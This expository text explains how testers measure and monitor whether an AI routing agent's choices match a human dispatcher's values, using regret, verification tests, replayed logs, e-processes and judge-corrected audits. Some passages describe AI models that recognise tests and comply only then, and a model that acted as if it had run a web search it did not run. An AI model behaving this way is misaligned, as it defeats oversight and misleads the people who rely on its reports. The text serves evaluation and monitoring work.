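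In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. That is a useful improvement, but the proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and estimates in larger environments can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. They estimated a distance of about 1.7 for the opposite reward, so the estimates were in the right order despite being inaccurate. A tester can get a baseline by measuring the distance between the supervisor's reward and a shaped copy of it.

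### Choosing a measure

The choice depends first on what the tester can see of the agent and what the supervisor can supply.

| Agent | Supervisor | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Best option only | Top-choice disagreement |
| Choices only | Costs or other sizes | Regret |
| Full ranking | Full ranking, no sizes | Top-choice disagreement, with tau or the share of reversed pairs |
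| Reward function | Fitted reward function | EPIC or STARC to screen versions, then regret on audited trips |

Tau can be calculated from whichever pairs the supervisor has compared, so it needs less work from the supervisor than the table may suggest. In a small grid game, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 examples of behaviour closely tracked scores from 1,200. They also asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to pick the better of two reward functions. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the tau score and 93% with it. The study was small, and because a program supplied the "expert" ranking, it doesn't show how well the score works when the expert is inconsistent.

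Regret can't be calculated if the supervisor can't say how much better one option is than another. Sriraman and Block argue that a numerical reward is then a "somewhat artificial construct", and they use the win rate instead, which is the chance that the agent's choice beats a randomly drawn option, with ties counting as half. Against a random pick from the four routes, P has a win rate of 87.5% and Q has 62.5%, so taking Q instead of P lowers the win rate by 25 percentage points. Because the win rate depends only on the order of the routes, taking the last-ranked one lowers it by 75 points whether that route is a few minutes slower than the others or leads to a collision. When mistakes can be serious, it is worth asking the supervisor for even rough estimates of these differences, such as how long a delay they would accept to avoid a particular outcome.

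The stakes also determine how to summarise regret. Over a thousand trips, fifty that each waste 4 minutes and one that wastes 200 give the same average regret, 0.2 minutes. If delay is the only harm, the average is enough. If the 200 minutes stand for a van stuck under a bridge, the tester should report the largest regrets individually and search for more cases like them, since a random sample of a few hundred trips would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand. Pass-or-fail tests on chosen cases may help with that search. Anyone tracking agreement over time needs to use the same measure throughout.

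## Testing the agent on a short list of chosen cases

Most trips in a random audit are ones where the agent and the dispatcher would have agreed anyway. A driving examiner instead picks a few manoeuvres that a bad driver is likely to get wrong. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, tried to build a "driver's test" of this kind for AI agents. They wanted the shortest list of questions that would work for any agent and that an agent could pass only if its choices were good by the human's values.

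Their definition of a good agent allows a margin, ε. An agent with policy π is ε-aligned if, in every state s:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from s onwards, and V^π(s) is the total the agent would get, both measured by the human's reward. The difference is the agent's regret, which must be no more than ε in every situation, not just on average. The routing agent with a w of 4 loses 4 minutes whenever P and Q are both open, so it is ε-aligned if ε is 5 minutes but not if ε is 3. If ε is zero, the agent must always pick one of the best options.

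A test can pass a misaligned agent or fail an aligned one. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest test that keeps both risks below chosen limits.

### From preferences to a test

Each of the dispatcher's preferences rules out half of all possible reward weights. Let Φ(A) list how much of each feature option A contains, and let θ list the reward for one unit of each feature. Someone with weights θ prefers A to B when:

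θ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

For the van, the features are minutes and schools, and the dispatcher's θ is (−1, −10). P takes six more minutes than Q and passes one school fewer, so the difference is (6, −1). Weighting it by the dispatcher's θ gives −6 + 10 = 4, so the dispatcher prefers P. The agent's θ is (−1, −4), which gives −2, so the agent prefers Q. Each possible θ is a point on a plane, and the points for which P scores higher than Q all lie on one side of a straight line, called a half-space. The points that lie in all the half-spaces, one for each comparison, form a region with flat sides, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope.

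The inequality has to be strict. An agent whose weights are all zero values every route equally, so its weights are consistent with everything the dispatcher chooses, yet it might drive T. The tester therefore has to find the weights under which the dispatcher's choices are optimal and exclude any under which bad choices would be equally good.

Comparing the four routes in pairs gives six preferences. In the table, m is the agent's penalty for a minute and k is its penalty for a school, so w is k divided by m.

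| Dispatcher's preference | Limit on the agent's weights | Needed in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| P over Q | k > 6m | Yes |
| Q over R | k < 14m | Yes |
| R over T | k > 2m | No |
| P over R | m > 0 | No |
| Q over T | m > 0 | No |
| P over T | k > −6m | No |

The first two limits can both hold only if 14m is greater than 6m, so m must be positive, and the other four limits then follow. With more features, software can find the redundant questions by linear programming, a method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum within linear limits. To check "R over T", the software sets m to 1 and finds the lowest value of k − 2 that the other limits allow. That value is 4, which is positive, so any agent that passes the other questions will also pass this one. Without "P over Q", k − 6 could fall to −4, so that question has to stay. The software should remove questions one at a time,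 because if two questions impose the same limit, each is redundant only while the other remains.

Two questions are therefore enough to check the whole ranking: does the agent prefer P to Q, and does it prefer Q to R? The agent with a w of 4 fails the first.

If all four routes are always open, the second question is unnecessary, and it would fail an agent with a w of 16 even though that agent drives P every time. Brown and colleagues point out that questions about two options that are both worse than the best one make a test too strict. But if P sometimes closes, Q becomes the best route and the second question is needed. The tester should therefore start from the situations the agent will face and ask about the best option in each. If the margin ε is 5 minutes, the test needs neither question and only has to catch larger mistakes, such as driving T.

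### What each kind of access can prove

Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible with four kinds of access if the agent is rational and its reward depends linearly on the same features as the human's.

| What the tester can see | What the tester does | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Reads them once and checks them against the limits | Exact alignment |
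| Rewards | Collects enough of them to solve for the weights | Exact alignment |
| Values | Recovers the rewards from differences between values, then solves for the weights | Exact alignment |
| Preferences | Asks one question for each limit that isn't redundant | Exact alignment |
| Actions | Observes the agent in chosen situations | Nothing for certain |

The van has two unknown weights, so two suitable scores are enough to find them. R's score gives m = 1, and Q's score then gives k = 4. Working from the agent's values takes one more step. The agent estimates a total of 28 for the turn towards Q, with 19 still to come after the first road, so that road must account for the other 9.

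Actions give a weaker result because a tie can look like a preference. Suppose an agent doesn't care about minutes or schools and always takes the first open route in alphabetical order. It drives P, or Q when P is closed, so it passes both questions. Shuffling the list would expose this agent, but an action still shows only that the agent ranked no other option higher. Brown and colleagues prove that actions alone can't verify exact alignment.

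### Choosing situations when only actions are visible

Brown and colleagues therefore tested three heuristics for choosing the situations in which to observe an agent. The simplest uses critical states, which are situations where the choice of action matters a lot. The idea comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. Their main definition compares the best action with the average one:

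max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and t is a threshold the tester chooses. When no values are available, Huang and colleagues suggest looking for states in which the agent's choice is nearly certain. They wanted to show people the states the agent itself treats as critical. For an alignment test, the tester instead calculates Q from the human's values and checks whether the agent picks the best action.

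The result depends on which other actions are available. With all four routes open, the dispatcher's best route counts as 30 minutes and the average route as 37, a gap of 7. With only P and Q open, the average is 32 and the gap is 2. A threshold of 5 would include the first situation and leave out the second, although the agent wrongly drives Q in both. The heuristic can also select a hundred versions of the same dilemma, because it doesn't check whether a new case adds anything.

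The other two heuristics do check. Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT, was originally a method for choosing demonstrations to teach an agent. It looks for a small set of demonstrations that together impose every limit on the weights. The tester then checks whether the agent would act the same way at every step of each demonstration. The third heuristic, ARP-bb, removes the redundant limits first and tests the agent only in the situations that produced the remaining ones. For the van, both heuristics test the same two situations, one with all the routes open and one with P closed. On a long journey, SCOT would check junctions that ARP-bb skips.

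Choosing the cases by calculation also makes sense because people are bad at noticing when a case is missing. Huang and colleagues asked 72 people to judge an agent that played Pong. One group heard only that the agent won 95% of its games, and the others saw sets of critical states, some with a deliberate fault. People trusted the agent significantly less when they saw it make a wrong move, but their stated trust did not fall significantly when the set left out a situation that the agent should have treated as critical. A dispatcher who reads a list of test cases may similarly notice a wrong answer but overlook that an important case was left out.

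### How well the tests worked

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, the agent has to cross an island on a small grid to reach a goal without entering the water. Two preference questions are enough for an exact test. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checks that it would rather walk on land than in water.

In a driving simulator, the tester no longer knew the human's weights, so the tester built the test from the human's answers to comparisons. The best tests correctly classified every agent as aligned or misaligned, and one of them had only six questions. Tests improved little after the first 50 comparisons. The human's answers were simulated, so these results show that the method works when the model of the human is right.

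In a pilot with real human answers, the test reached 72% accuracy. Brown and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, and they admit that they had no justification for their procedure for deciding which agents were really aligned. The true accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than 72%. The pilot gives no reason to expect that a test built from a dispatcher's answers would be as accurate as one built from simulated answers.

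### What the proofs assume

The most demanding assumption is that the agent's reward uses the same features as the human's. Suppose an agent ignores schools but adds five minutes for each left turn, and Q happens to have two left turns. The agent scores P at 30, Q at 34 and R at 38, as the dispatcher does, and passes both questions. It would still drive past a school if it could do so without turning left.

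Brown and colleagues reply that a reward can be linear in complicated features, and that a neural network could learn those features. This largely answers the objection that real preferences aren't simple weighted sums, but it doesn't help a tester find out whether the agent has learned the same features as the dispatcher. The tester can, however, add cases that separate the feature of interest from its likely substitutes, such as a road with a school but no left turns.

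The proofs also assume that the agent is rational, acting optimally by its own reward, so checking its weights or preferences would miss a fault such as a route search that stops too early. Asking about preferences would also miss the gap that the UK AI Security Institute found between language models' answers and their actions, so the tester should also observe what the agent does in the same cases.

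Finally, the dispatcher's answers have to be consistent with the dispatcher's real values. Suppose the dispatcher clicks Q by mistake while the tester is building the test. An agent must then prefer Q to P to pass the first question, so the test passes the agent with a w of 4 and fails any agent that shares the dispatcher's real values. If each of the dispatcher's two answers is right 90% of the time, both will be right only 81% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 94%, if the mistakes are independent.

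An agent whose choices are partly random needs a similar allowance. If it picks the right route 90% of the time, it gets a perfect score on a 20-question test only about 12% of the time. Repeating each case and setting a pass mark is better than failing the agent for one slip.

### Cases from more than one environment

Passing a test in one place may be weak evidence that an agent will pass in another. For example, an agent with a w of 7 passes on the four routes but can fail on a new road. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, tests in two specially designed environments can verify alignment across infinitely many others. A dispatch office probably won't have such environments, so it will have to choose from real districts.

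Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how to make that choice in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They aim to teach an agent the right reward, but testing also needs cases that narrow the possible weights. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if its options never differ in some feature that matters elsewhere. For example, if every route in a district passes exactly one school, no number of questions about that district will reveal w. A second district might have one school road that saves 8 minutes, which the dispatcher refuses, and another that saves 12, which the dispatcher accepts. Adding those two questions to the test narrows the passing range from 6–14 to 8–12.

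Larian and colleagues' method applies the same idea in two stages. It repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new limits, then picks questions within the chosen environments the same way. They tested it on two kinds of grid world, with 50 layouts of each, and left ten of each 50 out of the teaching. On these unseen layouts, agents taught this way had zero regret in one kind of world and close to zero in the other. Agents taught with the same number of randomly chosen questions had more regret. The method needed about 4 to 12 layouts on average. The experiments assumed a teacher who knew the true weights and never made a mistake, and the unseen layouts resembled the others.

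Larian and colleagues also compared types of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because each one counts as many comparisons. Comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited, because they can be made between any two trips. A tester doesn't need some of that extra precision, since it comes from ranking trips that a good agent would never make.

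### Drawing cases from the work log

A log of real trips is a good source of cases because it contains closures, late parcels and odd junctions that a tester might not think of. But a random pair of trips may reveal little. In one of Larian and colleagues' grid worlds, lava was the main danger, but randomly chosen pairs rarely differed in whether the agent touched it. Most pairs of delivery routes probably don't involve a trade-off between minutes and schools either. The tester should search the log for situations that impose a new limit on w, and keep a separate random sample to estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

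Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the random part of this approach on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from a model already in use, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 types of misbehaviour. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check whether the forecasts had been right. A routing agent could be tested in the same way by restoring the traffic, closures and remaining parcels from a past decision and letting the new version choose.

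The forecasts were most useful when the rate of misbehaviour had changed substantially. For the 13 types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12. Prompts the team had collected because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in 7. Across all 20 types, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

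The worst forecast was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, so a dispatch office should replay old decisions with the same maps and traffic feed that the live agent uses. Like any random sample, replayed work will probably miss very rare failures, so a tester has to write test cases for them by hand, starting with the low bridge.

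### Rerunning the test after every update

Once the cases exist, running them again takes little effort. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, its prompts or its main documents change. The developers then use the results to decide whether to accept or reverse the update. For the van, a new map should also trigger the test, because it can change the agent's routes even if w stays the same.

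*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, adds a simple measure of how much an update changed:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here g is the outcome that each version chooses for case x. If the new version chooses differently in 6 of 200 stored cases, D is 3%, and those 6 are the cases to inspect first. Some of the changes may be improvements. In *RADE*, the outcomes are broad types such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person, so D doesn't count a change in the content of an answer. A routing test should therefore treat each route as a separate outcome. D also doesn't count mistakes that both versions make, so the tester needs the dispatcher's judgement of each case as well as the old version's choice. *RADE* recommends using a fresh set of unfamiliar cases alongside the permanent set. For the van, the fresh cases could come from newly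 opened roads.

A language model may fail a single case by chance, and an overall score can hide a serious fault. *CASPER* (2026) follows earlier work in recommending that testers look at groups of related cases instead. Suppose 10 of the 200 cases involve a school, and the agent gets all 10 right before an update but only 5 after it. The overall score falls by only 2.5 percentage points, even though the agent now gets half of the school cases wrong.

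Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. For *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers manually checked code written by several versions of Claude. One version wrote a database function that passed every test, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The researchers suspected a hidden change in the provider's systems, but ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure. Repeated runs on both days would have helped distinguish the two. A company that rents its model should therefore run the test on a schedule as well as after known updates.

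The test stops being informative if developers train the agent on the test cases. The agent could learn to take P from this depot, and so pass, while keeping a w of 4 everywhere else. Developers need some cases to find faults, so the tester should keep a second set hidden from them and replace any case that leaks. New versions are easy to write. For example, a choice between a 41-minute route with no school and a 35-minute route with one also tests whether w is above 6.

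Saisubramanian argues that waiting until training is over to check the agent leaves little room to correct a wrong reward, and describes a method in which a person judges explanations of the reward while the agent is still learning it. Since the agent learns from those judgements, they can't replace the hidden cases.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can recognise the test could pass every hidden case and behave differently outside the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if an agent's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, a finite test of behaviour can't distinguish an aligned agent from one that complies only during tests. To show that such an agent can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when a prompt openly indicated a test. The model complied less reliably when the prompt only implied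 one.

The proof doesn't show that any agent in use behaves this way, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can still find real failures. A failed case is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. If the agent drives Q in the test, it has a fault whether or not it recognised the test, but if it drives P, it may do so only in the test.

An agent is less likely to recognise a test when the cases come from real logs. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled 5.1% of the conversations simulated from real logs as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. For several sets of conventional tests, the figure was 99–100%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The similar rates for simulated and real conversations don't prove that the model couldn't tell them apart, but the results suggest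 that replayed work is much harder to recognise as a test than conventional tests are.

Agents that use tools are harder to fool, because a simulated tool may give an unrealistic response. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in OpenAI's internal coding work. When a judge saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the team gave that model the original record, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about chance.

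A tester can make a routing test harder to recognise by spreading the cases through a normal shift, with real addresses and the usual tools, while keeping the routes the agent chooses from reaching a van. Santos-Grueiro concludes that a tester needs information from inside the agent, as well as its behaviour, to rule out that it complies only when tested. The simple routing agent's score log provides this information, because the tester can use it to calculate w from trips that the agent had no reason to treat as a test.

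## Watching agreement over time

Rerunning a stored test can show that the agent has changed, but the stored answers go out of date. If the dispatcher's w has fallen from 10 to 5 since the tester recorded the answers, an agent that drives P still passes, although the dispatcher would now choose Q. Somebody therefore has to keep asking the dispatcher about recent trips while the agent is in service.

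### Why checking can't stop at deployment

Liang and colleagues prove their result with a case that also applies to the van. Suppose the van makes 1,000 trips, and the dispatcher switches once from preferring P to preferring Q. The switch is equally likely to come at any trip, and the roads and traffic look the same before and after it. An agent that never learns from corrections can't tell when the switch has happened. Its best plan is to drive P for the first 500 trips and Q for the rest. It will still get about 250 trips wrong on average, and twice as many if the number of trips doubles. An agent that learns the right route from its first correction makes at most one error per switch.

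The proof assumes that corrections are truthful and identify the right action, so it doesn't cover careless clicks. Liang and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. In household tasks, one agent could ask questions before acting but couldn't take corrections afterwards. After the change, it chose correctly 35.7% of the time, worse than the 44.8% for an agent with no memory. It had mostly stopped asking because its memory already contained an answer. The agents that took corrections reached about 68%. The experiment reversed the users' preferences systematically, so it was a harsher test than most real changes of mind would be.

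Like the agent, a tester cannot tell from records of routes and traffic that the dispatcher has changed their mind. The agent's behaviour can also change without retraining. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate AI agents, reports that the literature recommends monitoring the agent's memory and retrieved documents, its tools, and its environment or workload.

### Choosing which trips to audit

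Auditing a random sample of trips shows how often the agent and the dispatcher disagree, but most of the audited trips are easy. The agent's score log identifies close calls, such as trips where the best two routes were less than five minutes apart. If 10% of trips are close calls, and the dispatcher disagrees with the agent on 40% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall disagreement rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9%. An office that audited only close calls would get 40% instead.

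An audit can oversample close calls and still estimate the overall disagreement rate without bias if it reweights the results. Suppose the van fleet makes 10,000 trips a month, and software selects each ordinary trip with a probability of 1% and each close call with a probability of 10%. The dispatcher then audits about 90 ordinary trips and 100 close calls. Each audited trip is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection, so an ordinary trip counts as 100 trips and a close call as 10. If the dispatcher objects to one ordinary trip and 40 close calls, the estimate is 100 + 400 = 500 disagreements, or 5% of all trips. Without the weights, 41 objections in 190 audits would give 22%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 190 random audits.

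The ordinary trips now have large weights, so a second objection among them would raise the estimate from 5% to 6%. Dropping them would still be a mistake, because problems like the narrow street, where the wrong route scores eight minutes better, don't show up in the score log. Every trip needs some chance of an audit, and the software should record that chance before anyone sees the result.

Monitoring can miss failures when it covers only some of a model's releases. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers companies that release some versions of a language model based on offline tests alone and send others to a live trial. In a simulation, a monitor that used only the results of live trials detected one kind of failure in just 1.7% of runs. The paper proposes auditing some of the releases that would otherwise skip the trial.

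### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose the office tolerates disapproval of 5% of trips and wants an alarm if the rate rises above that. It could run an ordinary significance test on each month's random audits, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

Adding each new audit to the old ones and retesting them all doesn't solve this. The usual test calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing is wrong, and counts anything below 0.05 as significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

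*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, describes a scientist who plans 280 tosses to test whether a coin is biased. The result falls short of significance, and a few dozen more tosses might give a clear answer. But the first test already allowed a 5% chance of a false positive, so the scientist can't add tosses and test again without exceeding that limit. A dispatch office would have this problem constantly, because new trips arrive every day.

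### Building an e-process

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the tester can check after every audit. It works like a series of bets. The tester starts with evidence of 1, and after each audit multiplies it by:

(chance of this result if the disapproval rate is 20%) / (chance of this result if the rate is 5%)

The office will tolerate a disapproval rate of at most 5%, and the tester guesses that a real problem would raise it to 20%. Each disapproval therefore multiplies the evidence of a problem by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each approval multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842.

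If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so this is a fair bet. If the rate is lower, the bet loses on average. A gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20, however long they play. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. An alarm set at 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how often the tester looks.

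Suppose the third disapproval comes on the tenth audit. The evidence is then 4³ × 0.842⁷, or about 19, just below the alarm threshold. Four approvals lower it to about 10. A fourth disapproval on the fifteenth audit raises it to 39, and the tester raises the alarm. An ordinary test of three disapprovals in ten audits gives a p-value of 0.012, which is significant if the tester planned exactly ten audits and one test. The e-process requires more evidence, but it allows the tester to check the results at any time.

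*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that the true chance of a false alarm may be well below 5%, because Ville's inequality gives only an upper limit. In this example, the evidence usually jumps well past 20 instead of reaching it exactly, which makes the test stricter than necessary.

If the true rate rises to 20%, the evidence typically grows by about 15% per audit and takes roughly 21 audits to reach 20. The delay varies widely by chance. The alarm comes within 18 audits about half the time, but it takes more than 27 audits about 31% of the time.

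The table shows roughly how many audits it takes to raise an alarm at other rates. The last column shows the number if the tester had guessed the rate correctly and set the multipliers to match.

| Disapproval rate the tester sees | Audits, betting on 20% | Audits, with the best bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Evidence tends to shrink | 145 |
| 15% | 48 | 43 |
| 20% | 21 | 21 |
| 30% | 10 | 9 |

The first row matters most in practice, because reviewers miss things. If 20% of the agent's actions are bad but reviewers miss half of them, they disapprove of only 10%. The bet on 20% then tends to lose evidence, although an early run of disapprovals could still set off the alarm. Even the best bet, which multiplies by 2 for a disapproval and 0.947 for an approval, needs about 145 audits. An office that has time for 40 audits a month would therefore do better to carry out 20 longer ones if that means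 catching nearly every bad trip.

A tester who doesn't know what rate to expect can put half the stake on each of two bets and add the results. In the worst case, the winning half has to grow 40-fold by itself to raise an alarm. That would take about 26 audits at a visible rate of 20% and about 179 at 10%, which is modestly more than if the tester had chosen the right bet at the start.

The guarantee depends on a few rules, which the textbook sets out for scientists who add to each other's experiments. The tester must choose each bet before seeing the result. After 50 audits, the tester can switch to the bet on 10%, but only for later audits. Once someone has decided to do an audit, it must also count, even if it reduces the evidence. If a manager removes a few disapprovals as "unfair", the alarm becomes less sensitive, and if the manager removes approvals, the 5% limit no longer holds.

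If the office knows in advance that it will look at the results only four times a year, it can replace the e-process with a group sequential test, which spreads the 5% allowance over those four dates. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that this can be more powerful than an e-process when the schedule is fixed. An office that wants to react to a complaint or a map update will probably prefer an e-process, because it can then look at the results at any time.

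### When the change comes late

A long good record delays the alarm. Suppose the dispatcher disapproves of only one of the first 50 trips audited, which lowers the evidence to about 0.0009. If the disapproval rate then jumps to 20%, the evidence has to rise from that low value, and an alarm takes about 72 more audits instead of the 21 it would take without the earlier record.

The tester can't fix this by resetting the evidence to 1 every month, since each reset brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. The tester can instead divide the stake in advance between possible starting dates. If a twelfth of it goes on a new e-process each month, a change at the start of a month takes about 39 audits to detect, because that month's share has to grow 240-fold. Zhou and colleagues use a version of this that allows for a new start at every audit. Alternatively, the office can start a new test with each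 version of the agent and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm per version, which seems reasonable if updates are rare.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a stream of results changes, where faster detection means more false alarms. The stream could be human corrections or the error rate for one group of cases. Raising the alarm limit from 20 to 100 would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 1%, but detecting a 20% rate would then take about 33 audits.

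At one audit a day, 21 audits take three weeks. In that time, a fleet that makes 50 trips a day would make 1,050 trips, and the dispatcher would object to about 210 of them. Five audits a day would cut the number of bad trips to about 42. The office should base its audit rate on how many bad trips it can tolerate before an alarm, because a monthly quota chosen for convenience may allow far more.

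### Adding cheap scores to a few human judgements

An AI judge can score every trip at little cost, but its scores may be wrong in a consistent direction. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few human judgements to correct such scores. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

judge's rate on unaudited trips + (dispatcher's rate − judge's rate, both on audited trips)

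Suppose the judge objects to 8% of 1,500 unaudited trips. On 100 audited trips, the dispatcher objects to nine and the judge to six. The judge appears to miss three percentage points, so we add three to 8% and estimate 11%. The audits alone would give 9%, but the judge objected to only 6% of the audited trips, which suggests they were easier than usual. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the audited trips are a random sample. The method also uses a weight, learned from past data, to reduce the judge's influence if its scores don't track the human judgements.

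The method then calculates a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm if this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the error rate during a trusted earlier period by more than a set tolerance. Like the e-process guarantee, this method's guarantee holds for as long as the monitor runs, and it requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with the 5% used here.

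At each time step, the monitor received one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In one experiment, a small language model was given harder questions starting at step 200, and in the other, an image classifier was given increasingly noisy pictures.

| Task | True average passed the limit | Alarm with labels and scores | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
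| Noisier pictures | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

A method that used no labels raised no alarm for the noisy pictures. The judges' scores helped, but they brought the alarm forward by only 30 or 40 steps, so the office would still wait a long time. Better judges helped more. In the question task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest. A poor judge can even delay the alarm, because combining two sources widens the range of possible estimates, which requires wider limits.

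Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period. If disapproval stays at 5% for 200 trips and then jumps to 20%, the running average doesn't reach 10% until 100 trips later, even if someone audits every trip perfectly. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for lasting deterioration. An office worried about a sudden fault after an update should start a new average when the update arrives.

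The gain from a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human judgements. At best, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). With a ρ of 0.5, 100 human labels are as informative as 133 at most. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much judges help when a company compares a new version of an agent with the old one. With 80 labelled tasks, using judges narrowed the interval around the difference by only 5%, about as much as adding 11% more labels would. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are fewer differences for the judge to detect.

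Li also found that a judge's errors change with the agent, even if the judge stays the same. On coding tasks, the judges accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. In customer service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a habit that the official score ignored. Human audits therefore have to use the current version's outputs. Rescoring stored anchor cases can show that the judge has changed, but not that it misjudges the agent's new outputs more often.

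### Stopping a task before it finishes

All these methods look for a change across many tasks. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics within a single task, so that an agent that is likely to fail can be stopped early. After each step, a judge or another scoring model rates the agent's work so far. E-valuator uses past tasks with known outcomes to estimate how scores develop in successful and failed tasks. At each step, it then calculates how many times likelier the current scores are in a failing task than in a successful one.

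If the likelihoods were exact, an alarm at 20 would again limit false alarms to 5%. E-valuator has to estimate them, so it sets the alarm threshold using a second group of past tasks. It records the highest value the ratio reached for each successful task, then picks a threshold that few successful tasks would exceed. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, it needs at least 59 successful tasks in this group. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred past tasks worked well.

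E-valuator was tested with three agents on six sets of maths problems and questions. On the question set HotpotQA, with false alarms limited to 40%, it stopped 78% of failing tasks and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. Stopping whenever the raw score fell below a fixed level caught 84% of failures but wrongly stopped 60% of successes. On a set of maths problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with E-valuator while generating 84% as much text. A dispatcher would not accept a 40% false-alarm limit, but it might suit a system that can easily restart a failed task.

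A simpler method may do as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests an alarm that goes off when the score first drops below a single threshold, set using past tasks. On maths problems and harmful conversations, this alarm caught a similar share of failures to E-valuator and caught them earlier. One version of E-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limit on one model when that limit was 5% or 10%. But in Sadhuka and colleagues' own tests, a single calibrated threshold caught far fewer failures than E-valuator (36% on HotpotQA). The two studies used different data, and neither shows that one method is always better.

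The quality of the scores seems to matter more than the method. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful outputs with a scoring model trained for that kind of data, but fewer than 80% with a general safety model. For a routing agent, dispatchers would need to label the past tasks, because a monitor calibrated on whether the parcel arrived would never flag Q.

### Watching each type of case separately

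A single overall rate can hide a change in one type of case. If disagreement rises from 1% to 5% on ordinary trips but stays at 40% on close calls, the overall rate rises only from 4.9% to 8.5%. An e-process that tests the overall rate against 5% would then need about 280 random audits to raise an alarm, even with the best bet. A separate e-process for ordinary trips, which bets on 5% against 1%, would need only about 73 audits of those trips. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in a system from a change in its judge, also runs a separate process for each type of case.

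But every extra test can raise another false alarm. With 20 types and an alarm limit of 20 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64% if the types are independent. Raising each limit to 400 brings that maximum back to 5%, but increases the number of audits needed to detect a 20% rate from 21 to about 43.

A rule called e-BH requires less evidence per type when several types go wrong together. With 20 types, it flags one type if its evidence reaches 400, two if both reach 200, or four if all reach 100. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged types at or below 5%, even if the types affect one another. This is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it may be enough for an office that will inspect each flagged type.

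Rare types also take a long time to audit. If one trip in a hundred involves a closed bridge, a random stream needs about 2,100 trips to include 21 of them. It makes sense to choose in advance a few types where mistakes would be serious or that an update is likely to affect, and to audit extra cases of each.
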